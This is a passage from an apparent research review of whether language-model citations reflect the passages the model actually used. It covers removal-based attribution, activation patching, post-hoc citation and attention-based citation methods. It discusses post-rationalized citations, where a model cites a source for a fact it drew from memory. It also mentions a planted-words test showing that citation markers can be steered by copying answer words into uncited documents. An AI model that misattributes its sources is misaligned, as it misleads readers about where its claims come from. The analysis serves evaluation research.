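A detector with an AUROC of 0.79 may sound useful, but most claims come from the passages, so most warnings would be false. Suppose that missing a memory claim is c times as bad as wrongly flagging a sound one. If a share p of the warnings is correct, flagging helps only when

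p × c > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + c)

If a false warning is as bad as a missed memory claim, flagging helps only when more than half of the warnings are correct, and no model's detector got above 45%. If a missed memory claim is three times as bad, 25% is enough. With that weighting, flagging cut the weighted error total by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by at most 7% for the other models.

### Contribution is not origin

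Removal-based scores were not much better than chance. The leave-one-out score of the highest-scoring passage had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. ContextCite, which estimates influence from many random removals, scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 runs per claim.

These methods measure a passage's contribution, or how much it raises the probability of a claim. As in the bridge example, contribution can be low when another passage or the model's memory could supply the same number, regardless of which source the model used.

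A passage's contribution to a claim can also be high when the claim comes from the model's memory. For example, a passage about *Smokey and the Bandit* may prompt a model to mention the film's release year. Without the passage, the model might not mention 1977, so the passage would get a high removal score. But if the passage said 1952, the model might still write 1977 from memory.

#### Two passages that can replace each other

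In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) show how often removing one passage at a time hides a model's reliance on passages. Qwen-3 8B answered 58.5% of 200 HotpotQA questions correctly with five passages, and 28.5% after one important passage was removed. GPT-5.2 fell from 69% to 48% on 100 questions.

For 51 questions where the search had found two supporting passages, they removed each passage separately and then both together. The answer score (F1) fell by 0.205 without the first passage, 0.186 without the second and 0.493 without both. Different questions depended on different passages, and removing whichever passage mattered more for each question lowered the score by 0.447 on average. The larger drop without both passages is therefore not good evidence of a strong interaction between them.

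For seven questions (13.7%), the model still answered correctly when either passage was removed, but not when both were. Either passage was therefore enough on its own, which is a more accurate description than Jain and Vedam's "jointly necessary". A leave-one-out score would suggest that the model had used neither.

#### What follows for rewards based on removal

SelfCite's reward is the sum of the drop and the hold, which had average AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.67. These low scores are another reason to doubt that such a reward would teach a model to leave remembered facts uncited.

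This conclusion is limited because Abbas and colleagues tested models prompted to cite, and a model trained with SelfCite might behave differently. They also reimplemented the scores instead of running the published system. Most importantly, SelfCite uses its reward to choose among citations for the same statement, whereas AUROC compares different statements. A score that is bad at finding remembered statements could still be good at finding the passage that contributed most to a given statement. The results are therefore evidence against using removal to test whether a statement came from memory, but they don't show how well removal trains a model to choose a citation.

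#### Seven uncited documents

Removal can also reveal influences that the citations leave out. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ten documents and asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly said that both were American and cited the two documents that HotpotQA lists as evidence. Faizan and Alharthi then removed one document at a time and had the model answer again. They scored each change as

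influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations

where both changes range from 0 to 1. Seven of the eight uncited documents counted as influential, and one of the two cited documents did not. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers reinforced the answer.

The example shows that an output can have a perfect citation score and still be sensitive to uncited text. It doesn't show that seven documents helped establish the nationality. "Yes" and "Both were American" have no words in common, so rewording alone can produce the maximum change in the answer.

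The average influence in this example was 0.97 out of 1, so none of the ten documents can have scored below about 0.65, including the cited one whose influence was supposedly weak. The cut-off for "influential" depends on the median score for the question, so it separates high scores from slightly lower ones. The model seems to have rewritten its answer after almost every removal.

This is also the only example for which Faizan and Alharthi report removal results. They scored answers and citations for 7,405 questions but left out the removal test because it would have taken about ten times as much computation.

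### Why the published rates differ

The substitution rates are much lower than the 57% for Command R+ and closer to the planted-words rates that Khan and Bhuyan measured on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Abbas and colleagues tested. The three kinds of rate estimate different quantities.

| | Command R+, planted words | Qwen2.5-7B, planted words | Qwen2.5-7B, value substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Adds words from the answer to a relevant but uncited passage | Adds words from the answer to a retrieved but uncited passage | Replaces a number in every passage |
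| What counts | The edited passage joins the citations | The edited passage replaces the citation | The answer keeps the original number |
| What it tests | Choice of marker | Choice of marker | Source of the number |
| Rate | 57% | 2.9–14.8%, depending on the dataset | 8.2%, or 4.6–16.3% depending on the distance |

A model can fail either test and pass the other. If it takes its facts from the passages but chooses its citation markers by matching words, it can pass the substitution test and fail the planted-words test. A model that answers from memory but cites carefully can fail substitution and pass the planted-words test.

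The closest comparison is on QAMPARI, which both studies used with Qwen2.5-7B. The planted-words rate was 9.1% (29 of 319) and the substitution rate was 2.4% (3 of 124). But the prompts and search methods differed, and three cases are too few to estimate the gap reliably.

Abbas and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than those for Command R+. They argue convincingly that the tests measure different things and that the 57% comes from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour. The third reason, which they consider the most important, is the mistake with titles. That mistake explains why their early rates of 12% to 22% fell within Command R+'s range of 12% to 57%. It can't explain why Command R+'s rates are high, because the planted-words test doesn't replace any facts and so has no titles to overlook.

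A causally grounded citation must pass both tests, because the statement must depend on the passages and the marker must identify the right one. Neither study ran both tests on the same answers, so their results don't show how often the two failures occur together. Adding the two failure rates would count some claims twice, and averaging them would mix two different faults.

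## Llama 3.1 8B: what happens inside the model when it cites

Planting words and substituting values test a model from the outside, but with an open model, researchers can also change its internal values while it runs. Van Dort and Heuss did this in *How Do LLMs Cite?* to find which parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct determine whether it attaches a citation.

### Copying values between two runs

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which 32 layers update in turn. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's information separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to the token's list, so a researcher can replace one component's output and let the rest of the model run as usual.

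Van Dort and Heuss ran short factual questions from the PopQA dataset through the model twice. In one run, they gave the model a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", before the question "What is the capital of Uganda?" In the other, they replaced the document with a sentence of the same form about something else. The prompt told the model to add "[1]" if it used the document, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. Unlike Khan and Bhuyan's prompt, this one lets the model answer from memory without misrepresenting the source of its answer.

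After naming the city, the model can open a citation with a bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers compared the two options by subtracting the full stop's logit from the bracket's. Logits are the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities, and a difference of 4 makes the bracket about 55 times as likely as the full stop.

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run into the other and measures how far this preference moves:

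score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is a logit difference. Suppose the difference is 4.0 with the relevant document and −4.0 with the irrelevant one. Copying one head's output from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises it from −4.0 to −2.4. The score is (−2.4 + 4.0) / (4.0 + 4.0), or 0.20, so this head restores a fifth of the preference for citing.

Copying in this direction tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the citation back. Copying from the irrelevant run into the relevant one tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* why the two tests can give different results. If a behaviour requires two signals, disrupting either one stops it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either signal is enough, disrupting only one has no effect, just as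 removing one of two passages that state the same fact has no effect.

### From a matching name to a bracket

In the first layer, the MLP adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document. This information is then passed to the second "Uganda", in the question. Copying the internal value at that second word from the run with the citation into the run without it is enough to restore the citation, and copying it the other way prevents the citation. Because the question has the same wording in both runs, the value must contain information about the document. Van Dort and Heuss interpret it as a mark that the same entity appears in both the document and the question.

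In the middle layers, roughly 10 to 20, many heads and MLPs contribute. Disrupting head 8 in layer 15 removes more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head typically recovers only 10–30%. This is expected if several conditions must hold at once. That explanation is still a hypothesis because the patches show which components matter but not how they connect.

The measure may explain some of the imbalance. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can bring the two logits closer together just by damaging the model. In the invented example, a patch that made the logits equal would reduce the difference from 4.0 to 0, so it would seem to remove half of the citing behaviour.

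Late layers raise the bracket's logit relative to the full stop's, and head 13 in layer 24 has an especially large effect. Because the measure compares only these two tokens, it is unclear whether such components make a citation more likely or just make the model less likely to end the sentence.

### Does the citation depend on the answer?

If a citation reflects where the answer came from, the model's representation of the answer should strongly affect the citation. Van Dort and Heuss found that this representation was not among the strongest influences on the citation. They conclude that one process can produce the answer while a separate one produces the citation from simple cues such as matching names. This would fit how Command R+'s citations moved toward copied words.

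The evidence for separate processes is suggestive at best, because patching detects only what differs between the two runs. If the model names Kampala in both, much of its representation of the answer is the same, so copying it from one run to the other would change little even if the citation depended on it. But a record of whether the name came from the document or from memory would differ, so the weak effect is evidence against the citation relying on such a record at that point.

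The irrelevant document also contains neither the name Uganda nor the answer, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that cites whenever the names match from one that cites when the document contains the answer. A third document that names Uganda without giving the answer, such as "Uganda exports coffee", would help. Matching the name is also a natural first step in looking up the answer, so citing and answering may share their early steps and differ later.

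To find out, researchers would need to map both citing and answering in the same model, and van Dort and Heuss mapped only citing. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers, and identified attention heads that read the prompt and others that supply remembered facts. When a passage credited "Knockin' on Heaven's Door" to Jacques Cousteau, the model named Cousteau as the writer. When they switched off heads that read the prompt, the model no longer named anyone.

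Some of these heads, mostly in later layers, copy the answer from the passage. A simple classifier reading their outputs distinguished copied answers from remembered ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The model therefore contains a signal about the answer's origin that it could use when citing. But the classifier was trained on passages with false facts, so it may do worse when the passage agrees with the model's memory, which is when post-rationalization is hardest to detect.

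### Turning citations up and down

Van Dort and Heuss then multiplied the outputs of the components they had identified by a constant, without retraining the model:

| Target | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing citations on PopQA | 1.2 | Over 90% appeared |
| Spurious citations on PopQA | 0.6 | 9 of 13 disappeared |
| Strictly correct citations on HotpotQA | 1.2 | Rate rose from 0.001 to 0.024 |
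| Correct answer and citations on HotpotQA | 1.3 | Rose from 4 to 124 of 6,808 questions |

The first result shows that these components strongly affect whether a citation appears but barely affect whether the answers are correct. The second supports the same conclusion, but with only 13 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 87%.

Across all PopQA questions, raising the multiplier produced more correct citations and slightly more spurious ones, and lowering it reduced both. The components therefore change how readily the model cites, rather than how well it recognises when a citation is due.

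The intervention may have added some citations that the model was right to leave out. The experiment counts a citation as missing when the model did not cite a relevant document. But the model may have answered from memory, and the prompt included the instruction "Never cite information you didn't get from the document." In such cases, the added citation is a post-rationalization.

HotpotQA is harder because the model must cite all the required documents and no others. The model improved more than twentyfold but still failed on 97.6% of the questions. Some failures were formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of using a marker. But making a model more likely to cite doesn't help it choose the right documents.

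The share of HotpotQA answers containing the correct text also rose, from 0.55 to 0.64. Components that only handled citations should not improve answers, so the model may use some of the same components for citing and answering. Longer outputs could also explain the increase, since they are more likely to contain the correct text by chance.

Value substitution would test the link to the answer more directly. Suppose the document says Gulu is the capital of Uganda. Some runs will follow the document and answer "Gulu", while others will answer "Kampala" from memory. If matching names drive the citation, the model should be about as likely to cite after either answer. Citing only after "Gulu" would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the model might just be detecting that the document doesn't support "Kampala".

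### How far the findings reach

The patching results come from one model that had no citation-specific training, and from questions that share the same sentence template. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching provides no evidence about behaviour on other kinds of prompts. The model was given only one short synthetic document, so it never had to choose between sources.

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula et al., 2026) studied a more realistic task, in which Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B wrote long reports from up to 15 documents. In both models, the MLPs contributed more at supported citations than at unsupported ones. MLPs store much of what a model learns in training, so memory may help a model cite correctly by confirming what it reads.

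In the smaller model, the attention and MLP outputs also pointed in more similar directions at supported citations than at unsupported ones. The best classifier for the larger model showed the reverse, which Dassen and colleagues take as a sign that the mechanism changes with size. But their two other classifiers for the larger model matched the smaller model's pattern, so the reversal may depend on which measurements each classifier used. The study also labels citations by whether the source supports the claim, not by whether the model used the source to write it.

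### Does a document's presentation change which source gets the credit?

Simple cues could also affect the choice between two documents that support the same fact. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, tested whether presentation is one of them:

1. GPT-5.4 searched the web and answered 129 everyday questions, and the researchers saved every step.
2. They chose 113 pairs of pages. Both pages in a pair came from the same search and appeared to support the same fact, which a human reviewer confirmed for 103 pairs.
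3. A language model rewrote one page from each pair in two ways, as continuous prose and as structured text with headings and lists. The two versions had to contain the same facts and be of similar length.
4. GPT-5.4 wrote the final answer again with each version, and with the two pages in either order. Everything else in the saved search stayed the same.

| Outcome | Structured text compared with prose (95% interval) |
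|---|---|
| Citations of the rewritten page per answer | +0.50 (0.20 to 0.84) |
| Chance that the answer cites the rewritten page at all | +4.5 points (−1.4 to 10.4) |
| Citations of the other page per answer | −0.02 (−0.28 to 0.24) |

Pages therefore got more citations when their text was structured, but structure did not clearly make GPT-5.4 more likely to cite a page at all. In the most striking example, two US State Department pages had nearly the same sentence about passports needing six months of validity. GPT-5.4 never cited the rewritten page when it was prose, but cited it three and four times when it was structured. It cited the other page every time.

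The effect may not come from layout alone, since the two versions also differ in wording. When Selvam and Ghosh kept the same words and only put each sentence on its own list line, the chance of a citation rose by 6.7 points overall. But in a subset they ran twice, it fell by an average of 5.0 points.

A page's position in the search results affected citation less than the original citation rates suggested. GPT-5.4 had originally cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a search and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. But moving the rewritten page above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 points, and the move had no effect in a similar test on 56 new pairs. Most of the original gap is therefore probably due to better pages ranking higher.

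*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) found that position and relevance had the largest effects on which of two sources a model cited first, while formatting had little effect. The inputs were constructed pairs of documents. *CITECHOICE* found a clear effect of formatting only on the number of citations, which *What Gets Cited* did not measure, so their results on formatting conflict less than they seem to.

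*CITECHOICE* measures which source an answer cites, not how much the model relied on it. The answers stated the shared facts about equally often with either version of the page, which suggests that the citation markers moved while the content stayed much the same. But GPT-5.4 may also have drawn more on the structured page because it was easier to use. To help separate these explanations, a test could put a false value only in the rewritten page and check whether answers repeat it more often when that page is structured.

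In 15% of cases, repeating the same run also changed whether GPT-5.4 cited the rewritten page, so any test that compares single answers needs a control.

### Comparing a model before and after citation training

Patching could show which part of the citing process training changes. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared original and trained models on a different skill, remembering which box holds which object. Training Llama-7B on arithmetic raised its accuracy on this task from 66% to 82%. The 72 attention heads that accounted for the original model's performance could still produce 88–89% of the trained models' accuracy on their own. Copying internal values from a trained model into the original also improved the original's performance. Training mostly strengthened an existing process, though it also brought in additional heads.

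The approach seems practical for other skills. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that the components it identified reproduced over 80% of the model's behaviour on most tasks, both before and during fine-tuning.

If citation training works in the same way, it may mainly strengthen name matching. The model would then cite more reliably, but its citations would depend no more than before on how it found the answer. Alternatively, the heads that copy the answer from a passage might begin to influence the citation marker. Disrupting those heads would then change the citation as well as the answer, which would be evidence of a causal link.

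LongCite-8B and the version trained further with SelfCite would be a good pair to compare, because they share an architecture and SelfCite's training rewards citing influential sentences. The researcher could test how the model chooses a source by comparing the logits of two sentence numbers instead of those of a bracket and a full stop.

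## Citing while writing or after writing

Besides training the model, a developer can change when the system chooses its citations. Usually the model writes its citations in the same pass as its answer, which is called generation-time citation. A system can instead select its evidence before writing the answer, or add citations after finishing it (post-hoc citation).

The term "post-hoc" covers two procedures. One searches the passages for text that supports the finished statement. The other computes which passage influenced the statement, and only this one aims at causal grounding. Suppose a model remembers from training that the invented Corvale Bridge opened in 1931, and passage 1 gives the same date. A search will find passage 1 and cite it. A computation of influence should find that no passage made much difference and leave the date uncited.

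| Arrangement | Can the citation affect its own statement? | What determines the citation? |
|---|---|---|
| Citing in the same pass | No, only later statements | The model's prediction of the next marker |
| Selecting evidence first | Yes | The model's choice of evidence |
| Searching afterwards | No | How well a passage matches the statement |
| Computing influence afterwards | No | How much a passage affected the statement |

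### Eight methods on four datasets

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four generation-time methods with four post-hoc ones, none of which computes influence. Nearly all the methods used Llama 3.1 8B. The test data were questions from ALCE and LongBench-Cite, sentences from scientific papers in REASONS, and factual claims from FEVER.

The main score, citation correctness, is an F1 score that compares a method's citations with the dataset's reference citations. It is unclear what the coverage score measures. It is described as the share of reference citations that appear in the response, which sounds the same as recall, but one method had 32% recall and 75% coverage on ALCE.

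The table compares two pairs of methods. The "retrieval" methods find relevant sentences before prompting the model. The "advanced" methods are CoT Citation, in which the model reasons step by step while it writes, and CEG, which attaches citations to a draft and verifies them.

| | Correctness, same pass | Correctness, afterwards | Coverage, same pass | Coverage, afterwards | Seconds, same pass | Seconds, afterwards |
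|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE, retrieval | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| ALCE, advanced | 21% | 42% | 37% | 75% | 17.2 | 6.1 |
| LongBench-Cite, retrieval | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| LongBench-Cite, advanced | 12% | 12% | 65% | 78% | 17.5 | 9.7 |
| REASONS, retrieval | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| REASONS, advanced | 27% | 26% | 97% | 99% | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| FEVER, retrieval | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
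| FEVER, advanced | 94% | 77% | 27% | 74% | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation for high-stakes uses because it has higher coverage, competitive correctness and moderate delays. Its coverage is higher in every row. But the retrieval rows are the fairest comparison, because the two methods in each differ least. In those rows, the generation-time method had higher correctness on three of the four datasets and was faster on three. The long delays of generation-time citation come mostly from CoT Citation's step-by-step reasoning.

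One result outside the table looks like a mistake. On ALCE, the simplest post-hoc method, which uses no retrieval, scored 88% on correctness with perfect precision, more than twice the score of any other method. On LongBench-Cite, the same method scored 4%. Its prompt also has the model answer and insert citations in a single response, so the method is hard to distinguish from citing while writing.

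#### What the scores leave open

On REASONS and FEVER, the post-hoc methods add citations to existing sentences. The passages cannot have influenced the wording of those sentences, yet the methods score up to 77%, so the score can't measure causal grounding. Similarly, on the question sets, an answer from memory gets full marks if its citation matches the reference.

The human evaluation also did not test whether the model used the sources it cited. Two annotators found that the cited sources supported every claim in 78% of post-hoc outputs and 69% of generation-time outputs.

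A causal comparison would need two experiments. In the first, researchers would delete the citation markers from one set of answers and have each method cite the same text. They would then remove the passages each method cited and measure how far the probability of each statement falls. This would show which method is better at finding the passages that mattered, except where another passage repeats the fact or the model remembers it from training. The second experiment would use value substitution to test whether a model that must cite as it writes relies more on its passages than one that writes without citing.

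### Searching for support

*CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) describes a way to correct citations after a commercial question-answering system has written its answer. The software splits the answer at its citation markers, counts the citations in each part, and replaces them with the same number of best-matching documents. One version bases 80% of the match score on shared words and 20% on the document's relevance to the question. It raised the share of correctly cited facts by 13.6% relative to the uncorrected answers and took 0.015 seconds per fact. Having a language model choose the documents raised the share by 7% and took 1.6 seconds per fact. The tests used 50 questions. The word-matching version made citations worse for a newer model that already cited well.

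In the same study, Maheshwari and colleagues checked facts that the cited documents did not support. For one model, about 80% of these facts appeared in another retrieved document, and the other 20% were invented. In the first group, they conclude, the model had failed to cite the document "from which it generated the given factual point". But the check shows only that a supporting document was available, and the fact may have come from the model's training instead.

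Word matching is also what the planted-words test detects. Copying words from an answer into an unrelated document raises that document's match score. A developer who corrects citations by word matching may improve support while making the markers easier to manipulate.

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, combine a search for support with a second round of writing:

1. The model drafts a cited answer from five passages, and an entailment model discards unsupported statements.
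2. The model answers the question again from each useful passage on its own. The entailment model checks these statements too, and the software labels each with the number of its passage.
3. The model merges the surviving statements into a final answer and keeps their citations.

With Llama 3 8B on ASQA, removing the entailment checks barely changed the share of correct short answers (41.59% against 41.63%), but citation F1 fell from 77.7 to 68.9. As in RSAT, citations can improve a lot while answer accuracy stays about the same. Part of the gain came from using the same entailment model, TRUE, for the checks that ALCE normally uses for scoring.

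The second step has a causal advantage that the scores don't measure. When the model sees only passage 1, no other passage can supply the date, so the label misidentifies the source only if the model recalled the date from memory. The third step weakens this guarantee because the model sees all the passages again when it rewrites.

### MIRAGE: tracing tokens back to passages

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIRAGE, which computes the influence of passages on an answer after the answer is finished. ContextCite also does this, by randomly removing parts of the context many times. MIRAGE instead removes all the passages once and then uses gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in the input.

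**Step 1: find the tokens that depend on the passages.** For each token in the answer, the software computes the model's next-token probabilities with and without the passages. The question and the earlier part of the answer stay the same. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where the sum covers every possible next token t:

KL = Σ P(t | with passages) × log [P(t | with passages) / P(t | without passages)]

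Suppose passage 1 is the only source of the bridge's date, and removing the passages lowers the probability of "1931" from 0.95 to 0.05. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the divergence is

0.95 × log(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.95) = 2.65

If the model has memorized the date and the probability falls only from 0.97 to 0.92, the divergence is 0.02. The software keeps tokens whose divergence is above a threshold, which can be set using examples labelled by people. Otherwise, the threshold is the average divergence across the answer plus one standard deviation.

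**Step 2: trace each of these tokens to the passages.** The software finds the token the model would have written without the passages, say "1928" instead of "1931". It then restores the passages and computes the gradient of P("1931") − P("1928") with respect to each passage token's embedding. A large gradient means a small change in that embedding would strongly affect the difference between the two probabilities.

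**The third step turns the scores into citations.** For each token in a sentence, the software keeps the highest-scoring passage tokens, either the top three or the top 5%, and cites the passages that contain them. The sentence gets all of its tokens' citations.

The first step removes all the passages at once, so a second copy of the date can't mask the model's reliance on them. The method may then cite both copies, which Qi and colleagues list as a possible source of misleading citations. Facts the model remembers are still a problem, as they are for other scores that compare its predictions with and without the passages. Abbas and colleagues found a very similar score informative but far from reliable.

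The threshold based on the average is also flawed because some tokens will almost always exceed it, even in an answer that came entirely from memory.

#### Agreement with people and with the model's own citations

Qi and colleagues first used questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu for which annotators had judged whether each document supported the answer. They kept the 1,144 test cases in which the model reproduced the answer the annotators had seen.

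| Method | Average agreement with annotators | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 68.0% | 33.8% |
| Entailment model after translation into English | 84.2% | 82.6% |
| MIRAGE, top 5%, threshold from labelled examples | 86.7% | 84.4% |
| MIRAGE, top 5%, threshold from the answer's average | 83.4% | 81.7% |

MIRAGE needs no separate judge or translation, which is useful in languages that entailment models handle badly. But the annotators judged whether passages supported the answer, so their agreement with MIRAGE shows that it finds sensible sources, not that those sources influenced the answer.

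The second test used the ELI5 questions. Two 7-billion-parameter models wrote cited answers, then the researchers deleted the citation markers and used MIRAGE to add new ones to the same text. Citation F1 rose from 30.6 to 45.6 for Zephyr, but only from 26.0 to 27.6 for Llama 2, because recall improved while precision fell. Both models had left more than half of their sentences uncited, so their citations were easier to improve on than those of a model trained to cite would be.

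One disagreement shows how hard such a method is to check. Asked how a library book sets off an alarm, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad prevents false alarms, and cited document 3. That document describes a security system whose owner can enter a code to stop the siren after setting it off by accident. The entailment model accepted the citation, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document doesn't support the claim that the code prevents alarms.

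However, a keypad is an odd detail in an answer about library books, and document 3 is its most likely source. If the model misread that document, a method that measures influence should identify it, just as it should identify a passage that led the model to confuse a date. Removing document 3 and rerunning the model would show whether MIRAGE was right, but the study includes no such test.

### Reading citations from one attention head

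*ContextCite* and MIRAGE need extra computation after the answer, but the method in *Reading Citations from Attention* records what one attention head does while the model writes. To choose the head, the researchers ran each model on 200 examples from LongCite's training data and used a separate embedding model to match each clause of an answer with the most similar source sentence. A head scored well if it attended to the matching sentence and lost points for focusing on a single sentence when the clause had no good match.

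The software then averages the chosen head's attention over each new clause and adds it up within each source sentence to get that sentence's share. From the largest share, it subtracts the normalized entropy, which measures how evenly the attention is spread on a scale from 0 to 1. If the result is above −0.7, the software cites every sentence whose share is more than half the largest.

Suppose the attention over four sentences is 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%. The normalized entropy is 0.51, and subtracting it from the largest share gives 0.80 − 0.51 = 0.29, so the software cites the first sentence. If all four sentences get 25%, the result is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, and the software leaves the clause uncited.

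| Method | Citation F1 on LongBench-Cite |
|---|---|
| Searching for similar sentences afterwards, four models | 65.8–68.2 |
| LongCite-8B's own markers | 72.0 |
| Attention head, three models without citation training | 82.7–85.3 |
| Attention head, LongCite-8B | 86.4 |

The highest score therefore belongs to a model trained to cite, although the method does not require such training. LongCite-8B gained 14 points even though the answers came from the same prompt in both cases, so its attention seems to contain better information about supporting sentences than its markers do. Reading citations from attention also avoids the loss of correctness that writing markers can cause, which was 8.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

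#### What attention shows about influence

An attention weight shows how much a head draws on a token, but not what the rest of the model does with the result. Later layers may not use that result, and other heads may bring in the information that decides the answer. By the middle layers, a token's representation also contains information from earlier tokens, so a head that attends to one sentence may pick up content from another.

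Another problem is that the researchers chose the head by how closely the text it attends to resembles the answer, which only tests whether that text supports the answer. A model could write 1931 from memory while this head attends to a sentence containing 1931, and the software would cite that sentence. Earlier work found that disabling a small group of such heads makes models worse at recalling facts from long texts. That is causal evidence about the group, but it doesn't show that a particular citation is causally grounded. To test that, a researcher would have to remove the cited sentence and see whether the answer changes.

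AT2 links attention more directly to the effect of removing documents. During training, it removes documents at random, records how the probability of the answer changes, and learns a weight for each attention head so that the combined attention predicts the change. Like the reward in SelfCite, these weights come from an intervention, but using them later doesn't require removing any more documents.

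In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) compared AT2 with QR, which selects heads that point to relevant documents, and with ICR, which weights all heads equally. AT2 and QR nearly always beat ICR. On two datasets with longer answers, attention-based methods improved on the models' own citations by at least 10% on average. All these scores measure support, so they don't measure whether AT2's link to removal makes its citations more causally grounded.

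Reasoning models raise another difficulty because they may copy a fact from a document into their reasoning and later take the answer from there, so the answer attends mostly to the reasoning. Buchmann and Gurevych got citations that better supported the answer when they hid the reasoning and recomputed the attention. But this measures the model under different conditions from those in which it answered, and the hidden reasoning may have been part of how it reached the answer.

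### Right answers with missing citations

The same study looked at correct answers with incomplete citations. One example asks for the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Document 2 says that the capital is Kinshasa, and document 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model may give the right date but fail to cite document 2, so a reader cannot check the whole argument.

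Buchmann and Gurevych call this citation failure, and they measure it only on questions that a model answers correctly. Otherwise a wrong answer, which no document could support, would count as bad citing. The table gives the average share of required documents cited for three of their 18 models:

| Model | One document needed (RepliQA) | Chain of two to four facts (MuSiQue) | Invented news (NeoQA) |
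|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |

Models usually cited the document that contained the final answer and missed those needed earlier in the chain. Most models cited too few documents, and the additional ones they cited were more often wrong.

A model that doesn't cite document 2 may have used the document without reporting it, or it may have named Kinshasa as the capital based on its training alone. In the second case, leaving out document 2 would accurately report what influenced the answer. Like LongBench-Cite, the benchmark still penalizes the omission, because its rules require models to cite relevant documents even for facts learned in training. These citations help readers check the answer, but a model trained on this score would learn to post-rationalize.

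NeoQA rules out memory as an explanation for missing citations because its news stories are synthetic. Llama-3.1-8B still missed more than a third of the required documents. Some of its correct answers may be guesses, since the questions are multiple-choice, but it probably used many of the documents it didn't cite.

Searching after the answer is written can fill some of these gaps. A search program that sees both the question and the answer was better at finding documents from early in the chain, and combining the model's own markers with attention and search gave the best average results. Adding document 2 helps the reader, but it provides no new information about whether the model used that document.

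### Selecting evidence before writing

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch et al., 2024) divides writing with citations into three steps. A model copies relevant spans from the documents, groups them by the sentence they will support, and then writes each sentence from its group and the sentences before it. The selected spans become the citations. In the version that people evaluated, the model combined the last two steps.

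| | Sentences fully supported | Seconds to check the text |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, evidence first | 94.4% | 35 |
| Answers, citing whole documents | 87.6% | 59 |
| Summaries, evidence first | 79.9% | 22 |
| Summaries, citing whole documents | 89.3% | 47 |

Shorter citations saved readers a lot of time. In the answers, the citations for each sentence averaged 48 tokens, compared with 2,153 when the model cited whole documents. Support was lower for summaries partly because a few phrases are less likely than a whole document to contain every detail.

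The formula for the last step makes each sentence depend only on its selected spans and the earlier sentences, but the actual prompt also includes the surrounding text, with the selected spans marked. The model uses that surrounding text even though the spans are selected first. Of 109 sentences that annotators judged unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details often came from the same sentence as the selected span or from an adjacent one.

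#### Forcing an exact quotation

Software can also make a model quote its sources exactly. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to get a model to give a document identifier and a word-for-word quotation after every claim. The first relies on the prompt alone. The second, constrained decoding, blocks any next token that would break the format or depart from the document's text. The third lets the model write an imperfect quotation, then replaces it with the closest text in the cited document. They call the third method "posthoc", although the model writes the citation along with the answer and the software only repairs the quotation.

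| Qwen3-8B | Right document, ASQA (F1) | Right quotation, ASQA (F1) | Right document, BioASQ (F1) | Right quotation, BioASQ (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.9 | 12.8 | 58.1 | 6.2 |
| Constrained decoding | 74.6 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 17.4 |
| Repaired quotations | 81.0 | 61.9 | 49.3 | 24.2 |

Both kinds of enforcement helped the model quote the right text, but they made it worse at choosing documents on BioASQ's biomedical questions. On ASQA, about 40% of attempts failed even after three retries, and in those cases the system declined to answer. On BioASQ, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of five documents, which suggests position influenced the choice.

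The constraint guarantees that the quoted words exist in the document, but it can't make a claim depend on its quotation, because the model writes the claim first.

### Changing the selected quotation

Even when the quotation comes before the claim, a model that remembers the answer may just select a sentence that agrees with it. To test whether the quotation affects the claim, an experiment must change the quotation after the model selects it and before the model writes the claim.

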